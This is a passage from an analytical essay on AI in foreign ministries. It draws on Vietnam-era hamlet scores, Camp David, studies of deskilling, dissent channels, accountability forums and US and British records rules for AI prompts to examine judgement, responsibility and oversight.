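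Each month American district advisers, mostly army officers, graded every hamlet in their district from A to E on 18 indicators. Nine covered security, such as guerrilla activity, and nine covered development, such as schools and health care. Hamlets that the Viet Cong controlled received a V. There were more than 12,000 hamlets in roughly 240 districts, so an adviser had about 50 to grade on average. Few advisers spoke Vietnamese well, so they depended on interpreters and local officials. They were also responsible for bringing about the progress they graded.

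The grades went up through the province to Saigon, where a computer combined them into one letter for each hamlet. Officials then classed everyone in an A, B or C hamlet as "relatively secure" and reported this group as a share of the population. By the end of 1967 the figure was about 67 per cent, and officials gave it to the press as a sign of progress. Readers could not tell how much of that percentage came from C hamlets, or which adviser had doubts about a grade.

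Combining the indicators could also mislead. Suppose a hamlet received a D on all nine security indicators and a B on all nine development indicators. Its average would be a C, so its people would count as relatively secure even though guerrillas still threatened them. The share of people counted as secure could also rise without any place becoming safer. If 1,000 people live in a secure town and 1,000 in a contested hamlet, 50 per cent count as secure. If fighting drives 500 people from the hamlet into the town, the share rises to 75 per cent.

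At the end of January 1968, communist forces attacked cities across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive. Advisers had graded conditions in hamlets, not the enemy's ability to attack cities, so the offensive didn't prove their grades wrong. But the public had taken the figure based on those grades as a measure of whether the United States was winning, which no adviser had assessed.

The system was revised in 1970 to reduce the advisers' bias. Advisers now answered fixed questions, and a computer in Saigon calculated the grades using weights they did not know. This made grades more consistent and harder to inflate, but an adviser could no longer explain why a hamlet had received a B, because the analysts who set the weights now judged what counted as security. Thayer thought the data useful for following trends, a more modest claim than officials had made to the press.

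### Where the responsibility goes

Theories of numbers and responsibility are easy to run together, but they explain different parts of these two cases.

The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials need methods that seem impersonal when others don't trust their discretion. He writes that "quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". One of his main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which developed strict rules for weighing costs and benefits because rival agencies, railways and power companies kept challenging its dams. Porter's theory fits the hamlet scores, which the Johnson administration published as doubts about the war grew. It fits the tariffs less well, because the formula gave officials so little protection from criticism that they denied having written it.

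James Scott, a political scientist, focuses more on what happens to the things officials count. *Seeing Like a State* (1998) begins with eighteenth-century German foresters who measured forests by timber yield. They ignored the plants and animals that villagers used, and then planted rows of a single species, which made the forest match their tables. The first generation of trees grew well, but later ones did much worse because the simplified forest had damaged the soil. Scott argues that states may rebuild the world to fit their categories. Similarly, when refugees raised the share of Vietnam's population rated secure, the war had changed the country in a way that improved the score, whether or not anyone intended it.

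The political theorist Dennis Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) made "the problem of many hands" a standard phrase for the difficulty of identifying who is responsible for an outcome when many officials contribute to the decision. Thompson rejected both the view that the person at the top must answer for everything and the view that only the organisation can answer. He would ask what each person contributed, and whether they acted knowingly and freely. For the tariffs, this would separate the President's choice of the formula from the mistake over φ, for which whoever selected 0.25 would have to answer.

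When many people contribute to a decision, it can be hard to tell who is responsible, and the wrong person may be blamed. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the system and its makers as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Neither the tariffs nor the hamlet scores had such an operator, but a foreign ministry easily could. If a summary lost a caveat, the desk officer who approved it would be an obvious person to blame, even if the cause was a standing instruction that the officer had never seen.

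In *Before Algorithmic Armageddon* (2024), the international relations scholar Toni Erskine argues that leaders who treat a machine as if it could bear responsibility for a decision to go to war may feel less responsible themselves, which would weaken an important restraint on the use of force. Neither historical case can test this psychological prediction, because nobody thinks a table of trade figures can bear responsibility. Whyte's crisis simulations offer weak evidence against it, since participants hesitated when the AI had authority. Researchers could test it by asking participants who would be to blame for a war, with and without a machine's recommendation.

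The essays on military AI in *Myth, Power, and Agency* (Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, 2025) treat agency as distributed between people and machines. Keeping a human "in the loop" is therefore a weak safeguard if the software has changed what that person sees and decides. In one essay, Marijn Hoijtink criticises armed forces that treat war as an experiment. Every failure can then be called a lesson for the next version, so none counts against the programme. A ministry could avoid criticism in the same way by continuing to call a tool a pilot.

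Fitzgerald regards the search for one accountable human as an illusion that helps make such systems acceptable. The article's examples show how abstraction can change what accuracy means. During the Vietnam War, American aircraft scattered sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail so that bombers could attack wherever a signal suggested trucks. A bomb could hit the location of the signal precisely whether or not trucks were there.

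Fitzgerald then extends responsibility to commercial users of data-driven systems, and here the argument conflicts with Thompson's. If everyone who uses such systems shares responsibility for an air strike, an inquiry has no particular person to question. It seems better to say that several people are responsible for different choices. But Fitzgerald is right that questioning only the last person to approve a strike would miss most of those choices.

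### Were human decisions any easier to inspect?

Ministers often did not make their choices in the open in the past either, although the argument can sound nostalgic for a time when they did. Anyone who read only the final memorandum on Chile would have missed Carter's early note that he did not want to break relations.

People can also be wrong about their own reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly preferred the pair on the far right. When asked why, none mentioned its position, and they cited qualities such as the knit instead. A minister may likewise give a sincere but inaccurate account of a decision.

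Anonymous authorship also predates computers. State Department telegrams went out over the secretary's name no matter who had drafted them, and the hamlet percentages would have hidden the advisers' doubts just as well if clerks had calculated them by hand. The problem can therefore arise without software, but software can make it larger, because one hidden choice, such as a standing instruction or a threshold, can affect thousands of cases before anybody questions it.

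Defenders of software can even argue that it makes choices easier to examine. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and colleagues argue that investigators can find bias in an algorithm by examining its data and stated objective, and by changing an input to see what happens. Chupilkin used the last method, changing the supporter of a customs platform. This test wouldn't work on a minister, who would remember the proposal when judging it again with a different supporter.

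This objection is strong, but how strong depends on what the ministry keeps. To repeat a language model's answer, an investigator needs the same version of the model, its settings, the full instructions and any retrieved passages. Even then, repeated runs may differ, and the model's explanation of its answer may be no more reliable than the shoppers' explanations. Slavina quotes Introna's warning that even experts struggle to find the assumptions inside information technology, whereas a user can examine a kitchen utensil just by looking at it.

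The comparison between a mind and a model leaves out how officials use models. When a minister acts on a forecast, an inquiry has to understand how the designers built the model, how it produced that forecast and why the minister believed it. A perfect log would help with the first two but not the third. Software usually adds a record without making the minister's reasoning, which was already the hardest part of the decision to inspect, any easier to examine.

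### When a tool reveals choices

The tariff formula was easy to expose because the rates, the trade data and eventually the method were public, the arithmetic was simple, and importers and economists had good reason to check it. The formula also made Trump's policy easier to criticise in one respect. If he had picked 20 per cent for the EU by instinct, critics could have called the number arbitrary, but they could not have found a mistake in φ.

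The hamlet scores had almost none of these advantages. The reports that might have explained a grade were in military files, and each office passed on less detail than it had received. After 1970 the people who supplied the answers did not know how they were weighted, and the readers in Washington who saw the grades had not seen the hamlets. Similar problems would arise with a model that summarises classified cables, or with visa profiles that applicants do not know exist.

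A foreign ministry cannot publish its cables so that outsiders can check a summary of them, but it can give a security-cleared inspector access to the cables, the instructions and the exact version of the model. The inspector must also be independent of the office that bought the tool, because that office has a reason not to examine it closely. Publishing the code alone would reveal little if the important choice was an instruction or a threshold that officials set later.

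How a ministry sets up a tool is also a choice. Slavina suggests that a military command might use a system for speed, while a diplomatic agency using the same system might want its staff to be able to contest the output. To contest it, officials need an interface that shows them more than one answer. The US Trade Representative could have printed the other three results for the EU beside the official one, with the name of the person who chose each parameter. That would have taken half a page and shown Trump that his officials were asking him to choose between 10 and 39 per cent.

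## What diplomatic judgement consists of and how it is learned

With all four EU results in front of him, President Trump would still have needed judgement to pick one and decide what the tariff was for. People on both sides of the debate about AI in diplomacy appeal to judgement without saying what it is, which makes their claims hard to test. Judgement is easier to examine in parts. Diplomats read a counterpart's intentions, draw on long experience of a place, weigh aims that can't be measured on a common scale, choose the moment to act, and sometimes tell their superiors that they are wrong.

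### Thirteen days at Camp David

In September 1978 President Carter brought Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, to Camp David, his retreat in Maryland. After thirteen days they signed two agreements, one of which led to a peace treaty the following year. William Quandt, a member of Carter's staff who took part, describes the talks in *Camp David* (1986), and Carter gives his own account in *Keeping Faith* (1982).

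Carter hoped that Sadat and Begin would come to trust each other by talking. He sat in on their first meetings, which went so badly that he kept the two men apart for most of the remaining time, while the Americans carried successive drafts of a single text between the delegations. *Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (Holmes, 2018) discusses this change of strategy.

Carter also had to judge timing. Sadat opened with a harsh official position but privately told Carter which concessions he was ready to make. If Carter had revealed them on the first day, Begin could have accepted them and asked for more. On 15 September Sadat packed to leave. Carter went to Sadat's cabin and told him that leaving would end their friendship and damage relations between their countries, and Sadat stayed.

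Begin's hardest choice was whether to give up the Israeli settlements in Sinai, which Egypt wanted removed. He had to weigh a promise to settlers, the military value of the desert and a treaty with Israel's strongest neighbour, with no common measure for comparing them. He agreed to let Israel's parliament decide, and it voted to give up the settlements.

The American ambassadors to Egypt and Israel were at the Camp David talks, so Carter could ask people who dealt with each government every day. The Americans were less good at judging governments that were absent. The agreement gave Jordan a part in negotiations on the West Bank, but King Hussein had not consented and refused to join.

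Sadat's foreign minister, Mohamed Ibrahim Kamel, resigned before the signing of the Camp David Accords because he thought they abandoned the Palestinians, but Sadat signed anyway. The Arab League suspended Egypt in 1979, and the talks on Palestinian self-government produced no agreement, so Kamel's objection was at least serious.

| Part of judgement | What software could have supplied | What a person still had to decide |
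|---|---|---|
| Reading intentions | Each leader's past statements | Whether Sadat was bluffing when he packed |
| Knowing a place | A digest of the Jordanian press | Whether to ask Hussein first |
| Weighing aims | The odds that Egypt would keep a treaty | What the Sinai settlements were worth |
| Choosing the moment | A record of earlier offers | When to reveal Sadat's concessions |
| Dissenting | A list of objections | Whether to resign over one of them |

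### What people learn by meeting

Carter misread Begin on at least one important point. After a late meeting on 16 September, he believed Begin had promised to build no new West Bank settlements while the talks on self-government continued. Begin insisted that he had agreed to only a three-month pause. Although the two men had spent twelve days together, they left the meeting with different ideas of what Begin had said, and a transcript would have been more useful to them than intuition.

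In *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, Holmes (2013) argues that meetings between leaders carry signals that make cooperation more likely. Many scholars of international relations instead dismiss face-to-face diplomacy as "cheap talk", because leaders have reasons to mislead each other and lose little by doing so. According to the University of Birmingham, leaders valued meetings but could not explain why beyond instinct. Holmes's explanation relies on mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when a person performs an action and when they see someone else perform it. Neuroscientists still dispute how much these cells help people understand intentions.

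*The Psychological Logic of Peace Summits* compares Camp David in 1978 with the failed summit there in 2000. It argues that leaders convey empathy through expressions as well as words, and that a skilled mediator can build empathy when the leaders fail to. This fits Carter's role in 1978. But the 2000 summit dealt with Jerusalem and Palestinian refugees, which were harder to settle than Sinai, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference in outcome was due to empathy.

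*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, combined experiments in which more than 24,000 people tried to tell lies from truths. They were right only 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Most were judging strangers with little at stake, so a diplomat who has dealt with someone for years may do better. Meeting a leader in person can also mislead. After first meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain privately described him as "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word".

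Long contact with a country gives a different kind of knowledge. In *AI Should Assist, Not Replace, U.S. Diplomats*, Siddiqui (2026) recalls meeting hundreds of people across Britain before the Brexit referendum. Many complained that EU migration was straining public services, a view she rarely found in the London press, and the embassy used these conversations to warn Washington of possible consequences. She believes data alone could not have revealed this mood. That seems too strong, since the anti-EU party UKIP had won Britain's European Parliament election in 2014. Still, the conversations could have shown her how people connected migration to their own lives, which the election result could not.

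### When a model may have written the message

William & Mary's *Face to face diplomacy* quotes Holmes on a drawback of meeting in person: "it also means you can be read". A negotiator who lets a model write their messages is harder to read, but the other side then learns less.

Suppose a negotiator sees an even chance that her counterpart wants a deal. Counterparts who want one add a warm personal line to 80 per cent of their messages, and those who don't add it to 20 per cent. When she reads such a line, the chance that he wants a deal rises to

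(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80.

Now suppose that models draft half of all messages and add the warm line 80 per cent of the time, whatever the sender wants. She cannot tell which messages they drafted. The line now appears in 50 per cent of messages from unwilling counterparts, and the same calculation gives a probability of 0.62. If models draft every message, the probability is 0.50, and she learns nothing from the line.

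Formal texts should lose less when AI drafts them. Ministers have always signed words that others wrote, and a diplomatic note matters because a government stands behind it. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents* describes software that would respect the conventions of such texts, in which "took note of" is neutral and "welcomed" implies endorsement. But if a model changes "took note of" to "welcomed" and a tired official misses it, the other side may see a concession that nobody intended. After a few such mistakes, negotiators may stop trusting deliberate changes too.

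Actions that require sacrifice are harder to fake than words. In November 1977 Sadat flew to Jerusalem to address Israel's parliament, and his foreign minister, Ismail Fahmy, resigned over the trip. Israelis could take the visit seriously because it required a political sacrifice. If words become less informative, governments may rely more on such actions, including visits and troop movements.

*Statement by Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan at the UN* (Balakrishnan, 2025) raises a larger worry. Singapore's foreign minister, who runs an AI assistant himself, told the Security Council that for eighty years diplomacy and deterrence had assumed "another human intelligence with a brain and a heart" on the other side. He warned that governments that hand strategic decisions to AI would remove a person's inhibitions and instinctive regard for life from the exchange. When AI only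 drafts a message, a person still decides, but the recipient may be unable to tell.

Prediction could also make signals less reliable. An essay from the Belfer Center suggests that leaders who fear that AI will predict their plans may use AI to design deceptions, and may even accept short-term losses to confuse a rival's model. Each side would then have a reason to distrust the patterns in the other's past behaviour.

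### Drafting as an apprenticeship

Junior officers learn much of their judgement by drafting, summarising and keeping records. In *AI is changing national security bureaucracy*, however, Raja Mohan describes this work as "procedural drudgery" that AI can remove.

A junior officer writing the note of a meeting has to decide which of forty remarks mattered, whether the minister's hesitation meant anything and how far to trust what he said. A superior who has known the minister for years then strikes out one line, adds a doubt to another and may explain why. If an AI assistant writes the note, the officer still sees the finished text and the superior still corrects it, but the corrections are to the assistant's choices, and the officer may never have made such choices herself.

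Visa work raises a similar problem. New American diplomats usually spend one of their first postings on it, interviewing applicants and judging within minutes whether they will go home on time. The work gives officers intensive practice in reading intentions, though they seldom find out whether they judged an individual correctly. *Are AI Consular Officers in Our Future?* (Hopper, 2026) notes that many people see this "drudge work" as an easy target for AI.

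That lack of feedback is a weakness of the old apprenticeship too. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argue in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that intuition becomes reliable when a setting has regular patterns and people get a fair chance to learn them from results. Firefighters and chess players often have both, but a diplomat may leave a post before finding out whether a prediction was right. Crocker (2026) points out in *Transforming Diplomatic Productivity with AI* that American officers can move as often as every two years and usually take their knowledge with them.

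Crocker, a former commercial diplomat, would use AI to keep more of what officers learn. After a meeting, an AI agent would ask the officer who she met, what they discussed and what should happen next, then file her answers for her successor. This could preserve details that summaries lose, such as a contact's record of wrong predictions, but it would not give the successor practice at deciding what to ask.

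### What happens to skill

The best evidence on loss of skill comes from other professions. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The fall suggests that experts as well as beginners can lose skill, although the examinations were not randomly assigned and a change in patients or workload could explain part of it.

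A junior officer's position is closer to that of someone learning a new skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to work with an unfamiliar software library and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. In a later test without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. Participants who asked the assistant to explain ideas tended to do better than those who simply took its code, but these groups were small and participants chose for themselves how to use the assistant.

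In a larger trial, the effect of AI on learning depended on the tool's design. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students in mathematics. An ordinary chatbot raised students' marks during practice by 48 per cent, but in a later exam without AI they scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice marks by 127 per cent and left exam marks about the same as those of students who had never had AI.

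The evidence that AI weakens independent thinking is weaker. *Should Diplomats Trust AI?*, by fp21, a think tank that wants foreign policy to rely more on evidence, cites a survey of 319 office workers in which greater confidence in AI went with less critical thinking. It also cites a study of nearly 700 people that linked frequent AI use to weaker critical thinking. Both findings are correlations, and people who dislike checking their work may use AI more. Citing an MIT experiment that measured electrical activity in the brain, fp21 also says that people "literally power down their brains" when they use AI. The experiment had only 54 participants, and lower brain activity while writing an essay does not establish a lasting decline.

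None of these studies tested diplomats. Teachers can see a loss of skill in programmers and students because code runs or fails and answers are right or wrong. A foreign ministry might not notice for years that its officers had become worse at judging sources, particularly if the AI assistant kept their writing good.

The trial with hints suggests that junior officers could write their own note first and then ask the assistant what they had missed. This would preserve the practice but lose most of the time saved. AI can also provide practice that a ministry could not otherwise afford. At a six-hour event described by Kruchoski, ten teams of American diplomats built training tools, including chatbots for rehearsing negotiations. An officer can make a bad offer to a chatbot twenty times without harming a real relationship, though she may be learning how the chatbot responds rather than how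 people do.

### Dissent and the shared summary

Someone who disagrees with a policy needs enough knowledge to object, a way to reach those in charge, and some protection afterwards. The Dissent Channel, which the four State Department officers used in the Chile case, mainly provides the last two. Messages must come from American employees and concern substantive policy, not personal grievances. Department rules call for an acknowledgement within two working days and normally a full reply within 30 to 60 working days. The rules forbid reprisals but do not require leaders to change the policy.

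In July 2021, 23 staff at the US embassy in Kabul used the State Department's Dissent Channel to warn of the Taliban's rapid advance and urge a faster evacuation. Kabul fell a month later. AFSA, the diplomats' association, also gives awards for constructive dissent, and The Foreign Service Journal (2026) lists those for 2025.

The channel and the awards can't help an officer who never saw the evidence for another view. Suppose one cable in a large file contradicts the rest, and an officer reading the file in a hurry has a 30 per cent chance of noticing it. If five officers read the file independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. If all five instead read a single summary that has a 50 per cent chance of including the point, the chance that any of them notices can't exceed 50 per cent, however many people read the summary. That is better than one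 officer reading the file, but slightly worse than two, who would have a 51 per cent chance between them.

A summary can also report a disagreement but leave out what makes it persuasive. In 2002 a classified US estimate recorded doubts within the government that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. The doubters included the State Department's intelligence bureau and the Energy Department, which had the experts on enrichment. The published version said that some specialists disagreed but, as a Senate inquiry found in 2004, did not name their agencies. A language model asked for a single balanced view could easily make the same omission in every file it summarises.

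Wider searches could help dissenters too. Siddiqui recalls that in 2013 her team in Baghdad warned officials in Washington about foreign fighters entering Iraq, but the officials assumed the country was stabilising. The evidence was scattered across local news in several countries. Software that gathered and translated it might have given the team a stronger case, although she also recalls that her institution later declined to act on AI-supported findings about disinformation.

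Crocker suggests that AI grade each report for original information and for how often other reports cite it. Grading for originality would reward an officer who finds something nobody else knows, but counting citations could penalise the same officer for years, because colleagues rarely cite a warning they don't believe.

A ministry could ask a model to argue against every proposal. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, found that groups thought more originally when someone really disagreed than when someone played the part. A model's objections may have the same weakness as an assigned critic's, since everyone knows it would have argued the other side on request. Sadat could tell from Kamel's resignation how strongly at least one colleague objected, which a list of arguments could not have shown him.

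### Assistants or replacements

Slunkin (2025), a former diplomat, says in *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, that AI could cut foreign ministries to "a bare minimum within the next fifteen to twenty years". He nevertheless urges the State Department to build a single AI system and to make promotion depend partly on skill with AI. He expects translators and much of consular work to go first, and negotiation to be the hardest function to replace. The Star's *Can AI broker peace?* (2026) similarly says that no serious diplomat would bet on AI to negotiate an end to the war in Ukraine.

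Slunkin expects AI to help negotiators prepare. Two AI agents could simulate a negotiation thousands of times. In his example, the simulations might show that mentioning a 1963 treaty alongside two concessions raises the chance of a deal by 34 per cent. That figure would describe the simulated negotiators, and nobody could check it against the real negotiation, which happens only once. A model trained on the counterpart's past positions may also fail to predict when he will change his mind.

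Practitioners writing in *The Foreign Service Journal* are more cautious about replacement but mostly favour the tools. Crocker wants officers to stop translating newspaper articles and spend the time with contacts. In 2014, Siddiqui had to interpret safety readings from Iraq's Mosul Dam without a hydrologist, and wished for software that could process them. She would not leave strategic judgement to AI, however, and says that overreliance can dull analytical instincts. In the journal's interview *At the Intersection of AI and Foreign Policy* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Atherton warns that AI's authoritative tone may lead political officers to think they know more than they do.

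fp21 accepts that the tools hold promise but doubts the assumption that a person working with AI will catch its mistakes. It cites a 2024 review of experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, especially on decisions, though they did better than people alone. It also cites a 2025 trial in which software developers took 19 per cent longer with AI while believing they were 20 per cent faster. Newer tools may have removed the slowdown, but the mistaken belief is a reason to doubt time savings that users estimate themselves, as StateChat's users did. fp21 also fears that the department will regard experienced officers, who are best able to check the output, as the easiest to replace.

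Diplomats' judgement was not necessarily good before. fp21's founder, Spokojny (2024), wants diplomacy to be "more science and less art". He would leave national interests, goals, ethics and personal relations to people, but warns that overconfidence in one's artistry can hide the faults of existing practice. Charles Maechling made a similar complaint in 1976, in a passage reprinted by the Foreign Service Journal (2026), objecting that foreign-policy officials never faced the kind of scrutiny that exposes weakness. Philip Tetlock tested 284 political experts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) and found that simple statistical rules forecast better than most of them. Forecasting is only one part of judgement, however, and nobody has tested the other parts nearly as thoroughly.

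Scholars of digital diplomacy describe three ways ministries might develop. In a "de-evolution" scenario, diplomats mainly gather data for AI systems that formulate policy. In an "augmentation" scenario, a ministry's own tools search its files and simulate solutions, while diplomats build trust and settle disputes. In a "virtuality" scenario, diplomats meet in virtual reality, and AI takes notes and translates so they can concentrate on each other. Ministries differ in money, leadership and tolerance of risk, so all three could happen in different places. The third depends on virtual meetings conveying faces and gestures well. Diplomats who used Zoom during the pandemic missed being in the same room.

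Little separates the first two scenarios. Crocker's agent could free an officer to see more contacts, or it could leave her collecting information for its database. Kruchoski observes that most bureaucracies respond to time saved on drafting by requiring more reporting. He thinks managers can choose otherwise, but they would have to leave the saved hours unfilled, even though an afternoon with a contact may produce nothing to report for months.

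## Who can be held to account

A minister who acts on a faulty summary may have to explain that decision. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship in which a person has to explain their conduct to a forum and may face consequences. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement. This requires an identifiable decision-maker, a forum entitled to ask, a possible consequence and, in practice, a record. If one is missing, the others achieve little. For example, a complete log does little to hold anyone to account if no forum can demand to see it.

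### What changes for each forum

Diplomats answer first to their superiors. An ambassador who doubts a line in a cable can ask the officer who wrote it why she put it that way. If she approved an AI assistant's draft, she may know only that the line looked right. A supervisor who rates her for promotion also has to guess how much of a good report is her own work. Reuters reported that StateChat helps select the boards that decide promotions, so one of the main ways a diplomat is rewarded or held back already depends partly on the tool.

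Legislators can summon officials and withhold money. In November 2023, the State Department's first chief data and AI officer told senators about the department's plans (Graviss, 2023, *Testimony of U.S. Department of State Chief Data & AI Officer*). A hearing like this can cover a whole programme, but legislators can't ask how a tool contributed to a particular decision unless they know that it did.

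Courts are the strongest forum when they agree to hear a case, because they can compel evidence. In the trial over the students' visas, officials had to testify about where the names came from and whose assessment they had relied on. A lawyer can't cross-examine a model, and would instead need the material required to reproduce its answer and an engineer to explain it. Many foreign-policy decisions never reach a judge. American courts generally refuse to review a consular officer's denial of a visa, a doctrine the Supreme Court reaffirmed in *Department of State v. Muñoz* (2024).

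Auditors can examine a system before anyone complains about it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, has compared 23 civilian agencies' lists of AI uses with the federal requirements. But it can only recommend changes, and much of its work is not public. GAO's *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations* (2026) lists 95 open recommendations for the State Department's chief information officer, all in areas such as cybersecurity and buying IT systems, and classifies 71 of them as sensitive.

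The public relies on elections, journalists and information laws. AI makes it cheaper to ask questions but no cheaper to answer them properly. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's information regulator, passes on complaints from officials in ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*. They say that requests written with AI can be long, repetitive and hard to interpret, which may explain part of the rise in requests in 2025. An authority can't reject a request just because a chatbot wrote it, though it can refuse one meant only to disrupt. Legislators can cause the same problem. Olle Thorell, a Swedish Social Democrat, used ChatGPT to write 180 parliamentary questions to ministers, according to Min (2025), in *Sweden’s prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*

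### The double black box

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia who spent ten years in the State Department's legal office, describes the hardest version of the problem. The outer box is the secrecy of national security institutions, and the inner box is an AI system whose workings people find hard to interpret. Either is manageable alone, because outsiders can test an opaque commercial chatbot by asking it the same question a thousand times, and a security-cleared inspector can read a secret memo. When the opaque system is inside the secret institution, outsiders can't test it and the few people with access may not understand it.

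In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, Patel (2025) reports that Deeks expects government lawyers to struggle to trace the data behind a model, especially if a contractor trained it. That would make it hard for them to judge whether an operation is legal. Deeks also thinks members of Congress may not learn whether analysts used AI to produce a key intelligence report, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. They may not want to know either, because both parties regard AI as essential to competition with China.

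The outer box probably matters more for a foreign ministry's AI assistant. If a standing instruction caused a summary to omit a caveat, an inspector could read the instruction in a minute and test its effect by changing a sentence. The inner box matters more for a model trained on thousands of past cases, where no single line explains a score.

Deeks mainly proposes a law that would restrict high-risk national security AI and make the executive report on it to Congress, as it does for covert action. Congress would receive notice of certain decisions made with AI, and a new joint committee would oversee the field. The law would also ban AI from nuclear command and control. She proposes an independent expert board with access to secrets, and asks the executive for "radical transparency" about why it uses AI and how it tests it.

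Patel, who works on national security at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, supports reporting but doubts that the covert-action model fits. A covert operation is a distinct, reportable event, whereas an AI system may run all day in the background and produce thousands of outputs, so Congress would need to specify which outputs require notice. An assistant that summarises cables is an extreme case, because no single summary looks important enough to report. She also asks whether legislators and their staff have the expertise to use what they receive, and warns that public explanations could turn into boilerplate.

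At a panel on the book in September 2025, Martin Lederman, a Georgetown law professor, asked whether AI, if it is generally accurate, differs in kind from the secret techniques that intelligence agencies already use. The question is fair, but auditors would first have to establish that the system is accurate, which secrecy makes difficult. Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box* also reports his view that intelligence staff in the Trump administration must "give the president the intel he wants or be fired". This objection is harder to answer, because internal lawyers can't restrain a president who dismisses them for trying, however well they understand the software. Deeks said she had become more pessimistic about technology companies as an outside check.

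Patel's own suggestions rely less on goodwill. Congress could demand unclassified summaries of the lists of high-impact AI that a presidential memorandum of October 2024 required national security agencies to compile. It has already required the government to consider declassifying important opinions of the secret surveillance court, and the public has learned from them how some programmes work. Congress could also make oversight staff answer directly to its committees. Patel points out that the agencies' chief AI officers must both promote and police AI, which gives them a reason to overlook faults.

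### Which prompts must officials keep?

Even a forum with full powers can examine only what officials have kept. On 21 August 2026 William Fischer, the US government's acting chief records officer, sent agencies the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Under the guidance, using an AI tool does not in itself create a federal record. Whether AI material counts as a record depends largely on whether officials relied on it for a decision, circulated it or saved it in an agency system.

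| Material | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Prompt saved in an agency system and shared for official purposes | Record |
| AI meeting summary that staff circulate | Record |
| Answer that nobody acts on | Not a record |
| Log that an employee keeps only as a reminder | Not a record |
| Log that the agency uses to investigate an employee | Record |
| Unmodified commercial software such as ChatGPT | Not a record |

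Even material that counts as a record can lose its protection. If a record only helped to create a later one, it may be "intermediary", and the agency can destroy it as soon as the later one exists. Suppose an officer asks an AI assistant to summarise the week's cables, edits the summary and sends it to the minister as a brief. The department has to keep the brief, but it could treat the prompt and the first draft as intermediary and delete them the same day. If the brief called an event "likely", an inquiry could not then tell whether the assistant or the officer had chosen that word.

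The guidance allows this deletion but does not require it. Under the same guidance, agencies' records must document how they form policy and allow scrutiny by Congress. A department could reasonably conclude that it should keep the prompts behind important advice. But each agency decides for itself, and the office that has to explain a mistake may be the same one that decided the draft was not worth keeping.

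A tool that a contractor builds for an agency is a record, so StateChat's own code should count as one. The commercial language model inside it probably does not, and its developer can withdraw it at any time. An investigator trying to reproduce an old answer might then have the question and the instructions but no model to run them on.

British rules are stricter about prompts that already exist. The ICO treats prompts and answers as open to information requests if staff used AI for work. If the tool stores past conversations, the authority must search them, and staff should move official material into the authority's records system. An error in an answer does not exempt it from disclosure.

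OrangeSlices AI's *Navigating the Future of Federal Recordkeeping*, an article on a government-contracting site, goes further and proposes keeping full session logs with their context and outputs. Officials who expect strangers to read every question may stop asking naive ones, which is a stronger objection than the storage required. If 62,000 users each asked ten questions a week, and each question took up 30 kilobytes with its answer and the retrieved passages, a year's log would come to just under a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

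### Politicians and their chatbots

The best-known release of a politician's prompts shows both the value and the embarrassment of disclosure. In January 2025 someone asked Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for the whole ChatGPT history of its minister, Peter Kyle. The department refused in *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025). Kyle had used one account for both private and official questions, and the department said that separating them would cost more than the legal limit of £600, or 24 hours' work. It suggested a narrower wording, which the requester used, and it released the official questions and answers a month later.

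The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) contains little that is alarming. Kyle asked which podcasts he should appear on, what digital inclusion meant, and how to explain antimatter and quantum physics. Checking the meaning of a term before a speech is part of a minister's job. The question closest to policy was why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI. ChatGPT gave ten reasons and a list of possible solutions, including government grants, but cited no sources. The release omits dates and the model version, and readers can't tell from it whether any of the ten reasons reached a policy paper. They also have to trust the department's division between private and official questions.

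Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, volunteered to the newspaper *Dagens Industri* in 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot LeChat for a second opinion, with questions such as "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" According to Min, critics replied that nobody had voted for ChatGPT. Kristersson's press secretary said that no security-sensitive information went into the tools and that they served as a sounding board.

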